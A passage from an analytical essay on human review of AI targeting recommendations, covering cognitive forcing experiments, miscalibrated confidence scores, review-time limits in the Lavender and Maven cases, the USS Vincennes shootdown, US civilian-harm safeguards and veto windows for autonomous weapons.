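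A forced delay requires less of the reviewer. The video plays for, say, 30 seconds before the label appears, and the reviewer will probably form an opinion while watching. In that time, the video might show the farmer working his way along the ditch, which a person burying a bomb has little reason to do. But the reviewer could also spend the delay reading another file.

The main evidence for both designs comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an experiment about food. Doctors already used checklists and pauses to catch hasty diagnoses, and the paper applied the idea to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 online workers in the United States looked at photographs of meals, found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. In some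 rounds, participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure. In others, they worked under one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or received it only if they clicked a button. Some rounds had no advice.

| | No advice | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
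| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing reduced the damage from wrong advice, but people who had no advice still did much better on those questions. On the full decision, which included the replacement, the share who followed wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably from each other, so the experiment supports them as a group but does not show whether answering first works better than waiting.

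Forcing probably made participants slightly worse at finding the right ingredient when the advice was right, since they did better with forcing when the advice was wrong but about equally well overall with and without it. The published averages imply that, when the advice was right, participants found the right ingredient about 67 percent of the time with forcing and 72 percent without. This estimate is rough because the averages are rounded.

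If people reviewing strikes behaved like people judging meals, which is a large assumption, forcing would prevent 16 approvals for every 100 wrong recommendations and 5 for every 100 right ones. If a mistaken strike is ten times as bad as a lost legitimate one, as in the cost model above, forcing is worthwhile only when more than about 3 percent of recommendations are wrong. In the worked example, 2 percent of all proposals are mistaken, compared with 15.5 percent of those that trigger a warning. Forcing would therefore do slightly more harm than good if applied to every proposal, but much more good than harm if applied only to those with a warning. Limiting it to those proposals would also save time. A 30-second wait adds up to more than eight hours for 1,000 proposals, compared with 58 minutes for the 116 with a warning.

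Users may also resist, and an officer who finds a prompt irritating can ask the command to remove it. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system were slightly lower, but not reliably so. Ratings of trust and liking were higher where performance on the AI's mistakes was worse, which is a concern for anyone who chooses software by user satisfaction. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also mentions initial evidence that users may prefer systems that do less to curb overreliance.

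Later results are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, lists cognitive forcing among the methods with positive effects. It also notes that studies often fail to relate their measures to the user's expertise or the difficulty of the task, both of which matter when a trained analyst reviews blurred video. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. That task resembles targeting more than decisions about meals do, because it involves judging from incomplete evidence whether somebody is dangerous.

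The failure was greatest among people with a low "need for cognition", who take little pleasure in effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar pattern. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy such thinking, but only from 3 to 6 percent among the rest, a rise that could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount when judged on the ingredient alone. Forcing gives people an opportunity to think, but some will not take it, particularly when the task is hard.

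### A stated confidence level

The 78 percent confidence figure on the reviewer's screen is also a kind of prompt. It requires no action, but a low figure should lead the reviewer to check more carefully. In the food experiment, the confidence figure appeared only when the AI was uncertain, which should have made it noticeable, but participants who saw it did not do reliably better than those who saw only the explanation.

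Such a figure can also be badly wrong for the place where the software is used. Suppose developers trained the software on pictures of people digging, half of whom were laying bombs. Its scores were accurate for those pictures, so 78 in 100 of the pictures that scored 78 percent showed someone laying a bomb. But on this road, only 1 in 50 people who dig is laying one. A score of 78 percent multiplies the odds by 0.78/0.22, or about 3.5. The odds start at 1 to 49, so they rise to about 0.07, which is a probability of nearly 7 percent. The software's figure is therefore more than ten times too high for this road.

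A reviewer who read "7 percent" would probably hold the convoy and send a patrol, while one who read "78 percent" might approve the strike. A command should therefore check a confidence level against what people in that area turned out to be doing before displaying it. If it can't, leaving the number out would be safer.

### Written reasons and rival explanations

When a written reason is required, the reviewer must explain in a sentence or two why the person is a lawful target before they can press the approval button. People often feel surer of a conclusion than their evidence justifies, and writing can expose this. A reviewer who writes "he is digging near a road at night" may notice that this also describes a farmer. The text is also saved in the file, where the approving officer can read it.

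If reviewers are asked for written reasons only after they have settled on a strike, they may justify the decision without reconsidering it. After dozens of files, they may also paste in the same sentence each time. Asking for the strongest fact against the strike as well as the reason for it would help, since stock phrases are less likely to fit.

Software can also suggest alternative explanations of the evidence. In the digging case, the screen might list clearing a ditch and repairing a drain next to the bomb label, along with an observation that would help distinguish them, such as whether the person carried anything to the hole. The reviewer has to mark what rules out each alternative or record that nothing does. This should help reviewers who have only one explanation in mind and look for facts that support it.

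The observation matters more than the list. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the task alone. A reviewer can replay two minutes of video to see whether a person was carrying something, but can't easily check a claim that the person's movements are typical of farmers. More information can also make people more willing to approve a strike, as extra detail did in *Black Box Warfare*.

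*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared two prompts of this type. The 214 participants, recruited online, reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to proceed. In the case of the person at the roadside, a reviewer given the assumptions prompt would look for an assumption behind the label, perhaps that people who dig at night have something to hide. A reviewer given the what-if prompt would consider how the assessment would change if the shape by the hole were a pipe.

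People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was the only reliable one in overreliance. Neither group differed reliably from people who had no prompt, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance is too strong. Ratings of mental workload were similar in all four groups. Participants considered the what-if prompt more helpful, although the group that used it had the worst results, which is another reason not to choose a prompt by its popularity.

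A regression in the same paper, as described in the text, conflicts with the raw counts. It puts the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group at only 0.45 times those in the group without a prompt, but the counts show that the assumptions group was the most accurate. It also rates people as more accurate on the faulty drafts, where the counts show that they did worse. The most likely explanation is that the model predicted inaccurate feedback and the text describes the results in reverse. In that case, the regression would favour the assumptions prompt over no prompt. But the same passage reports no significant difference between those two groups, so the question stays open until somebody repeats the experiment.

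### Opposing arguments and moral reminders

Assigning a colleague or a second program to argue against the strike, whatever the evidence, goes further than listing explanations. The screen shows the opposing argument, for example that the person is making no attempt to hide and is following the line of a ditch. The reviewer has to answer the strongest point before approving the strike. This should help because staff may hesitate to contradict a superior, and nobody can accuse an assigned critic of disloyalty.

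However, a critic who objects to every strike gives no sign of which strikes are doubtful. q then falls to the base rate (2 percent in the worked example), and alert fatigue is likely to follow. A command could avoid this by assigning a critic only when another check has raised a warning.

A moral reminder restates the reviewer's duty without adding facts about the target. Just before approval, the screen might display the duty to take all feasible precautions and the question "Could the convoy wait or use another road?" The reviewer then confirms having considered it. This should help someone who knows the rule but is thinking only about the bomb. It could save the farmer even if the reviewer still believes the label, because a 20-minute wait would give a patrol time to look more closely. But reviewers will probably stop reading the reminder if its wording never changes.

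*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell et al., 2025) studied how military cadets respond to opposing moral advice. For three months, 62 American cadets with an average age of 19 worked in a simulated command post as part of a course on military strategy. A robot adviser with a lifelike face helped 41 of them gather intelligence and validate targets, and a human adviser helped the other 21.

The cadets then faced a written dilemma about a war. They had five options: sacrifice all the soldiers to save the civilians, sacrifice all the civilians to save the soldiers, or choose one of three compromises in between. They answered first without advice, then again after their adviser recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. Finally, the same adviser recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and the cadets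 answered a third time.

After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answers, and 28 of those 30 changed them again after the second. Readers can also work out the other cadets' answers from the published totals.

| | Changed after the first advice (30 cadets) | Did not change after the first advice (32 cadets) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after the second advice | 28 | 6 |
| Ended with their original answer | 16 | 26 |
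| Ended with a different answer | 14 | 6 |

Tossell and colleagues call the return towards the original answers a "moral rebound". They think cadets deferred to the adviser for a while and then reasserted their own values. The written explanations fit this interpretation. The share that mentioned protecting civilians rose from 33 to 57 percent after the second advice, and few cadets wrote that they were simply following the adviser. Another 26 cadets never changed their answers.

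The same numbers also fit suggestibility. Every cadet who changed after the second advice moved in the direction it recommended. If cadets were only returning to their own values, they should have stopped at their original answers, but 13 of the 30 who had moved at first ended with an option that spared more civilians than their original choice. Some of those who did return to their original answers may also have been following the advice, because a cadet who had originally chosen to save all the civilians would end at that option either way. The cadets' explanations can't settle this, because they wrote them after deciding.

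The experiment had no comparison group of cadets who answered again without advice. Such a group could have helped because some people change their answers whenever someone repeats a question, perhaps taking the repetition as a hint that they were wrong. Every cadet also received the advice in the same order. A better experiment would have one group answer three times with no advice, give another only a neutral request to reconsider, and give two more groups the two recommendations in opposite orders. The results would point to suggestibility if cadets always ended near the latest advice, and would support the rebound if they returned to their original answers whatever the order.

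If the cadets were suggestible, whoever writes the last message before approval has considerable influence over the decision, and a prompt for attacking would work as well as one for restraint. Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing values at the same time, which would remove the advantage of coming last. They also suggest asking people to consider specific ethical guidelines before they finalise a decision. Their experiment did not include such a reminder, and the second advice was a poor substitute because it recommended a particular outcome.

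Robot and human advisers had nearly the same effect. The first advice changed the answers of 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Several cadets wrote that they distrusted a computer's morals, but the robot's advice evidently still had an effect overall. The dilemma was also far from a normal strike decision. The law of armed conflict forbids the deliberate sacrifice of civilians that the first advice favoured, whereas a warning about a farmer relies on a rule the reviewer already accepts.

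### Keeping commanders in practice

Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, want AI to develop commanders' judgement, whereas the test of a prompt so far has been whether it improves the decision in front of the reviewer. The two teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School and draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and act on it. People acquire this ability by making decisions and reflecting on them. Officers who repeatedly accept a machine's answer are therefore practising deference, and may lose their own judgement even if the answers are good. Ringquist and Thompson accept that an officer who routinely ignores useful tools is also being imprudent.

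This argument is philosophical and does not measure how much judgement officers lose, or how fast, but it gives a reason to prefer some prompts to others. Answering first keeps the reviewer in the habit of interpreting the video. A finished counterargument from a second program may lead to a better decision in the case at hand, but the reviewer has not had to work it out and may be no better prepared when the network fails.

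A real strike is a bad place for reviewers to practise. If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, the officer's mistakes could harm a farmer or a convoy. Commands could largely avoid this by training reviewers on old files, where they answer first and then learn what the person was actually doing. That feedback is often missing in operations, and without it people may only become more confident in their mistakes.

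AI could also prompt commanders to consider their own condition. A watch that records sleep could warn an officer who is about to approve a strike that he or she has been awake for 20 hours. The warning would need no information about the target, so an outdated database could not prevent it. Many officers would probably object to the surveillance, though, and a tired commander with no replacement can do little with the information.

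### Which designs have evidence behind them

Answering first and a forced delay have the best support. However, that support comes from an experiment in which civilians judged meals, and it can't separate the effects of the two methods. Forcing methods also failed in the psychiatric study. The evidence for questioning the machine's assumptions is weaker, since Ghosh and colleagues found no reliable advantage over having no prompt. Showing a confidence level alone made no reliable difference in the food experiment.

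Support for using opposing arguments is only indirect. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the methods with positive effects, and the cadets clearly responded to opposing advice, but their judgements did not necessarily improve. The case for requiring written reasons and for moral reminders rests on argument. Everyone in the writing experiment gave written feedback, and Tossell and colleagues asked every cadet to explain each answer after receiving advice, so neither study can show the effect of writing.

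A command may not need to build much to use the best-supported design, in which reviewers decide before seeing the software's judgement. If reviewers already record a decision before any warning appears, the software only has to withhold its label and recommendation until they have recorded it, and show the warning while they can still change it.

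## How time and the number of targets limit review

Prompts to reconsider a decision take up a reviewer's time, and a command that strikes hundreds of targets a day has little time to spare.

### The arithmetic of attention

A simple division gives the time available for each strike proposal:

minutes per proposal = reviewers × working minutes ÷ proposals.

The following figures are invented. Five reviewers working eight hours each have 2,400 minutes in total, so if 500 proposals arrive in a day, they can spend an average of 4.8 minutes on each. If the software flags 58 proposals, the same share as in the worked example, and reviewers spend 15 minutes on each of those, the flagged proposals take 870 minutes, or 36 percent of the reviewers' time. That leaves about 3.5 minutes for each of the other 442.

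This is a good exchange if the detector performs as it did in the worked example. It would then catch 9 of the roughly 10 mistaken proposals among the 500, and those 9 would get the longer review. But if the detector shares a faulty database with the targeting staff and catches only 54 percent of the mistakes, almost half of them get less attention than they would have without warnings.

| Proposals a day | Minutes each, without warnings | Share of the day spent on warnings | Time left for each unflagged proposal |
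|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 9.6 | 18% | 8.9 minutes |
| 500 | 4.8 | 36% | 3.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 73% | 45 seconds |
| 1,380 | 1.7 | 100% | None |

When proposals double from 500 to 1,000, the time available for each unflagged one falls by nearly four fifths. In practice, reviewers would probably stop spending 15 minutes on every warning long before they ran out of time for everything else. The overload would then lower h.

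The daily average also overstates the time available in the busiest hours. If a quarter of the 500 proposals arrive in a single hour, each of the five reviewers has 2.4 minutes per proposal. They can postpone reviewing a bunker until the evening, but a truck may be gone by then.

### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known figure for review time comes from an investigation by +972 Magazine (2024) of Lavender, software used in Gaza. The investigation relied on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers, whom it identified only by initials. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. That list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people at one point. The officers said they often spent only seconds on a name, mostly to confirm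 that the person was a man. Fortune could not verify their claims.

The 20-second figure comes from one source describing their own practice, according to The Conversation. It is not a measured average. The Conversation also cites a Middle East Eye report from the year before, in which an Israeli intelligence source said human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told reporters that analysts must examine targets independently and verify that they meet the definitions in international law. It also says that the computer's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). The military denies using AI to identify terrorists, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, but Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that it did not deny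 that Lavender exists. The two sides disagree about what the software was for, but both could be telling the truth about review, since the military described the rules for analysts and the officer described his or her own practice.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. At 15 minutes each, the same list would take more than 1,150 days. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was only 90 percent accurate. If that means one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the longest list did not belong there. Checking that each target was a man would remove only the women among them. The data behind Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers, and a male rescue worker whose habits resembled a militant's would pass the check.

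According to Fortune's summary, officers hurried partly because most people on the list were of such low importance. But killing a junior fighter brings little military advantage, so the proportionality rule allows less harm to nearby civilians. A careful reviewer would therefore have to spend longer judging whether the expected harm was too great.

### The Maven Smart System and the pace against Iran

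US officials have confirmed some of what the press reported about AI in the Iran campaign. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said its forces use AI tools to manage large amounts of data, as Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported in the first week. Senior officials also said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. Maven's effect on the pace of strikes is less certain. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in this war. Al-Monitor (2026) only assumes that it played a central role in that pace.

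Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the vendor, Palantir, said that in 2003 it took 50 to 100 analysts six months to target a thousand sites in Iraq, and that one person did the equivalent work in the Iran war in far less time. The Rudaw opinion piece that reports his remark also cites a Washington Post report that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included language models, compared with fewer than 100 before it used AI. Neither comparison includes time spent checking the results.

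The table shows how many people would be needed to review the reported numbers of targets if each target got 15 minutes of one person's time and each person worked eight hours.

| Reported pace | Source | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours | Press reports and CSIS | 31 |
| 300 to 500 a day after three weeks | CSIS estimate cited by Al-Monitor | 9 to 16 |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day | White House count cited by the Arms Control Association | 11 |
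| 5,000 a day processed, not struck | Washington Post report cited by Rudaw | 156 |

These are small numbers for a country at war, so a shortage of time for a short check was avoidable, even on the first day. In 15 minutes, a reviewer can look up the date of an image and perhaps request a new one, but can't watch a building for a day to see who goes in.

The number of strikes per day is also a poor measure of how rushed the reviews were. Central Command's intelligence staff keep a database of thousands of potential targets, according to Hvylya, so analysts could have examined many of the first day's targets months or years earlier. Those reviews may not have been rushed, but they may have been out of date, like the database entry for the Minab school.

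### More targets, all of them lawful

Shereshevsky, with Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued that target-generating software can enormously increase destruction even if every strike is lawful. More time for checking would not answer this objection. The law of armed conflict does not require a force to attack every lawful target, and armed forces have left many alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not reach them all. Shereshevsky compares a human staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with software that generates 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. At that rate, limited capacity no longer keeps the number of attacks far below what the law would allow.

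The proportionality rule does little to prevent this, because it applies to each attack separately. If lawful strikes kill an average of one civilian for every two attacks, a hundred strikes would kill 50 civilians and 18,250 would kill more than 9,000, yet no attack becomes less lawful because of the others. An advisory warning about mistaken strikes would not help either, because none of these strikes is mistaken and a perfect detector would never give a warning.

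Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical. He leaves open whether armies that hate each other would destroy much less in a crowded city without such software, or would attack as many targets as their staff could find. He and Shany consider, as one remedy, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that rely on decision-support systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed numerical limit, or could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. States would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a defender might respond by hiding more of its forces among civilians.

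Supporters of the software can reply that faster tools give people more time to check targets. A defence official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection" for civilians. In an invented example, 20 staff have 9,600 minutes a day between them. They spend 80 minutes preparing each target and 16 minutes reviewing it, so they complete 100 targets a day. New software cuts the preparation to 10 minutes per target.

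| The command's choice | Targets a day | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 16 minutes |
| Keep the same number of targets | 100 | 86 minutes |
| Keep the same review time | 369 | 16 minutes |
| Attack as much as possible | 600 | 6 minutes |

The same tool can multiply the review time by five or cut it by more than half. The reply is therefore right that the software can free time for review, but only if the commander accepts fewer strikes than the staff could produce. If CSIS's tenfold figure is right, the US command used much of the time saved on the first day of the Iran war to strike more targets. A command that says it used the time for checking could support that claim by recording how many minutes its staff spent on each target before and after the software arrived.

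### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

In Gaza and Iran, the attacker largely set its own pace. On 3 July 1988, however, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes believed that an approaching aircraft left them little time to decide. The ship was fighting small Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, which had about 290 people on board.

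The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Although the investigators were officers in the military that had shot down the airliner, and their superiors concluded that nobody aboard the ship was culpable, their account of the data is damaging to the crew.

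The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft climbing steadily to 13,500 feet inside a civilian air corridor. These data fitted an airliner much better than an attacking fighter. However, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that people had to make that judgement. Kahn and colleagues therefore go too far when they repeat the claim that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner.

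The mistake began early in the flight, when an operator received a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had pointed his equipment at the airfield, and its range setting did not follow the airliner automatically, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never reappeared, but a crew member labelled the track "F-14" on the large display, and most of the team accepted the label.

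In the last minute or so, the officer who passed on tactical information repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship. His own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence relayed the reports without checking the figures on his own console. He later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable and that the data had meant nothing to him. The captain's large displays could not show altitude in real time.

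About three minutes before the launch, one man noticed the aircraft slowly climbing, jumped up and told the captain and the air-defence adviser that it was possibly a commercial flight. Captain Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him and went on. According to the investigation, the warning was two words, "possible COMAIR", and did not mention the climb. If the man had told the captain that the aircraft had climbed throughout its flight, the captain could have checked this at a glance.

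Crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had also judged that the aircraft was an airliner on a pilgrimage flight. They said they had told an officer on their own ship, but he did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat to his ship and turned his attention elsewhere.

Captain Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Meanwhile, the ship was turning hard at 30 knots, one of its guns had jammed, and books and loose equipment were falling off the desks. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the report's conclusion that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. A medical team suggested that people who are certain of a scenario may reject whatever contradicts it. Later that day, the crew still reported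 that the aircraft had been descending at 7,800 feet.

The machine's data reached the captain through colleagues who had already made up their minds. According to the investigation, he might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system alone. This is therefore not a clear case of automation bias, nor of algorithm aversion, because nobody weighed the machine's data and decided to distrust it.

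It is uncertain whether a machine warning would have saved the aircraft. The head of Central Command thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", which suggests that an alert contradicting it could have changed the decision. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that this one report had settled the decision. He thought the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft like an F-14, because it kept approaching and answered none of the ship's radio warnings. If he was right, an alert would have had to establish that the aircraft was civilian, not just raise doubt about the F-14 label.

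The rule on unidentified aircraft may have mattered as much as the stress. Under the guidance at the time, crews had to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Central Command ordered the guidance corrected after the investigation. A change like this improves decisions without taking any of the crew's time, which matters most when a captain has less than four minutes to decide or a supervisor has seconds to veto.

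### Caps, second reviewers, referral and records

A command that sets its own pace can protect review time by limiting the number of proposals. In the invented example, if it wants 10 minutes for every unflagged proposal and 15 for every flagged one, the five reviewers can handle about 226 proposals a day, less than half of the 500. This cap forces staff to decide which targets matter most before sending them for review, and it restores some of the restraint that limited capacity once imposed.

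The objection to the cap is that lawful targets beyond it may survive and attack someone. A commander will want to lift the cap when troops are under fire, and probably should be able to, but each exception should expire after a few hours or the higher rate will become normal. Staff could also evade the cap by combining six buildings in one proposal, so the cap should count aim points rather than proposals.

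A second reviewer helps most when they examine the evidence independently. In the earlier cost model, one reviewer with h = 0.6 and r = 0.2 gave an expected cost of 0.79 per flagged strike. If two of these reviewers judge independently and either can stop the strike, h rises to 0.84 and r to 0.36, and the expected cost falls to 0.55. But spending another 15 minutes on each of the 58 flagged proposals would leave only 1.5 minutes for each of the others. If the reviewers rush instead, and each heeds less than about 44 percent of the correct warnings, the two do no better than one unhurried reviewer.

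Several people aboard the Vincennes could have caught the error. Captain Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to another post and left an inexperienced one in the position that should have provided a check. Four of the crew believed the aircraft was descending, but the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was not sure they had reached that view independently. A second reviewer should therefore open the imagery or sensor data before hearing the first reviewer's opinion.

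Referral sends a flagged strike to a more senior officer, who may know more about the campaign and feels less pressure to please the person proposing the strike. But if one officer receives all 58 flagged proposals, that officer has about 8 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. If the reviewers heed warnings at the same rates and forward only the strikes they would call off, the officer receives about 15 and can spend half an hour on each. But roughly 4 of the 9 correct warnings then never reach the officer.

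A senior officer's approval also adds no safeguard if the officer cannot check the evidence. Captain Rogers told his superiors at the regional task force that he intended to fire on an F-14 and asked whether they concurred. They agreed on condition that he warn the aircraft first, but they did not have time to verify his information. A command can avoid this by letting reviewers answer "not enough information" and having that answer stop any strike that is not urgent.

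Logs and later audits cannot save the people in a particular building, but a command can use them to check whether its reviewers are actually reviewing targets. The software can record when a reviewer opened the file, whether the image appeared on the screen, what warning the reviewer saw and how many seconds passed before approval. A run of 20-second approvals would then be on record rather than disputed between a newspaper's sources and a spokesman. The Vincennes tapes recorded an operator pressing one button more than 20 times while the system waited for a colleague to finish an authorisation. They did not show what the captain or his air-defence adviser had done at their consoles, because the investigators could not extract the data from the display system. A log of a strike decision should above all record the screen of the person making the decision.

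Auditors also have to examine enough cases. In the worked example, 2 of the 884 unflagged proposals were mistaken. An auditor who checks 100 of them at random has about a four-in-five chance of missing both mistakes, and the command may then wrongly conclude that its review is sound. Auditors would do better to examine every report of civilian harm, add a random sample of other strikes, and occasionally give reviewers test files with a known error.

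### The US civilian-harm programme

The US military began building many of these safeguards but has since dismantled much of that work. In August 2022 the Pentagon published an action plan on civilian harm with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The Pentagon placed specialists in the regional commands to study who lives and works around a target. The NPR report *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how they watched people going in and out of a building and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough.

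The plan also supported red teams, groups that independently look for other explanations of the evidence to help prevent mistaken identification. The Army reopened a school for them in 2023. Joint Special Operations Command developed training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals.

By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026). That month, senior officials proposed shrinking or abolishing the programme. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asked his top commanders to choose between a 65 percent staff cut, a small central office and abolition. Nine chose the staff cut, which preserved the most of the programme, and two rejected all three, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program,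 Poll Showed* (2026). Central Command pressed to keep all 16 of its specialists and warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

The cuts went ahead without an announced decision. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress requires the Pentagon to operate, shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. The Army stopped paying for the red-team instructors and for a data platform that would have stored reports of civilian harm in a standard form. The Intercept also reported that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments.

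In May 2026 the inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives and might be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. The under secretary for policy said reviews were under way but did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance.

*From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the retreat has contributed to more civilian casualties. That is plausible, and the commanders' warnings support it, but nobody has shown that a full staff would have stopped any particular strike. The database error about the Minab school also persisted through the programme's years of growth.

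The programme may be partly restored. Fadel and Bowman reported on 31 August that it had fallen from more than 150 specialists to about two dozen, and that a proposal, which Hegseth had not yet signed, would raise the number to about 70. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that a multinational group on protecting civilians, which the United States had helped to found, met at NATO headquarters in September without an American delegation.

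## Warnings when the weapon does not wait for an answer

Extra reviewers and longer reviews help only if the strike waits for the review to finish. An advisory warning has the same limit, because it can affect the weapon only through a person who receives it, understands it and can still change the outcome. Once the weapon can attack without that person, a correct warning may have no effect beyond being recorded in the log.

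### Asking permission, announcing an attack and losing contact

In a hypothetical case, a command sends an armed drone to search farmland for rocket launchers. The drone's software finds a truck carrying a long load, labels it a launcher and detects several people walking towards it.

If the drone needs permission to attack, it sends the operator a picture with a warning about the people, then circles until it gets an answer. A busy operator may read the warning two minutes late. A real launcher could fire or drive away in that time, but the drone does not kill anyone while it waits.

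If the drone will attack unless the operator vetoes the attack, it sends the same picture and warning, then starts a countdown. The operator is now a supervisor, and has to finish reading and thinking before the countdown ends.

In the third case, jamming has cut the radio link. The software may still detect the people, but nobody receives the warning.

A weapon with both manual and automatic modes, such as the Patriot, can move from the first case to the second at the flick of a switch. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight, as the US Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

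The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) counts a sentry gun as fully autonomous even if a commander can turn it off. An off switch makes a warning useful only if someone has time to read the warning and use the switch before the weapon hits its target.

### Inside a 10-second veto window

Suppose the drone in the second case allows 10 seconds for a veto. The warning takes 1 second to reach the supervisor, who takes 2 seconds to notice it and 6 to judge that the people are farm workers. Pressing the button, sending the command back and turning the drone away take another 2 seconds, for a total of 11. The drone therefore attacks, even though the supervisor made the right decision with a second left.

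The supervisor has only 5 of the 10 seconds to make a judgement, because the delay in the link, noticing the alert and aborting take up the rest. If another drone starts its countdown at the same moment, the supervisor turns to it after 9 seconds, too late to do anything.

A better message could save more time than a faster link or a louder alarm, which might save a second. For example, the warning could give the number of people and their distance from the truck so that the supervisor does not have to count them. The software could also send the warning when it first detects the people, before the countdown starts.

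The 2 seconds for noticing apply only if the supervisor is alert. Hawley quotes an Army general who described the Patriot operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are poor at watching for rare events, and someone who has had little to do all day also needs time to work out what is going on.

In 2026 the US advocacy group ARI proposed that Congress require that a human have at least 5 seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. ARI argues that people need about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of car drivers, which is weak support for a rule about judging targets.

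The effect of the rule would depend on when the delay starts. In the example, a 5-second window that began when the drone sent its alert would leave no time for judgement. A minimum delay also does not determine whether the weapon fires if the supervisor never answers. ARI wants weapons that wait for human approval to be the norm, but a weapon that fires after 5 seconds without an answer does not wait for approval.

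### What silence means

If the supervisor does not respond, the weapon has to either attack or hold. Attack-by-default means it attacks unless the supervisor stops it, and hold-by-default means it attacks only if the supervisor approves.

This comparison assumes that every proposed attack comes with a warning and that the supervisor answers in time with probability a. Attack-by-default stops a mistaken strike only if the supervisor answers in time and heeds the warning, so it stops a share ah of mistaken strikes. Hold-by-default stops a mistaken strike unless the supervisor answers in time and approves it, so it stops a share 1 − a(1 − h). Replacing h with r gives the share of legitimate strikes lost under each default. The table uses h = 0.6 and r = 0.2 from the earlier cost model.

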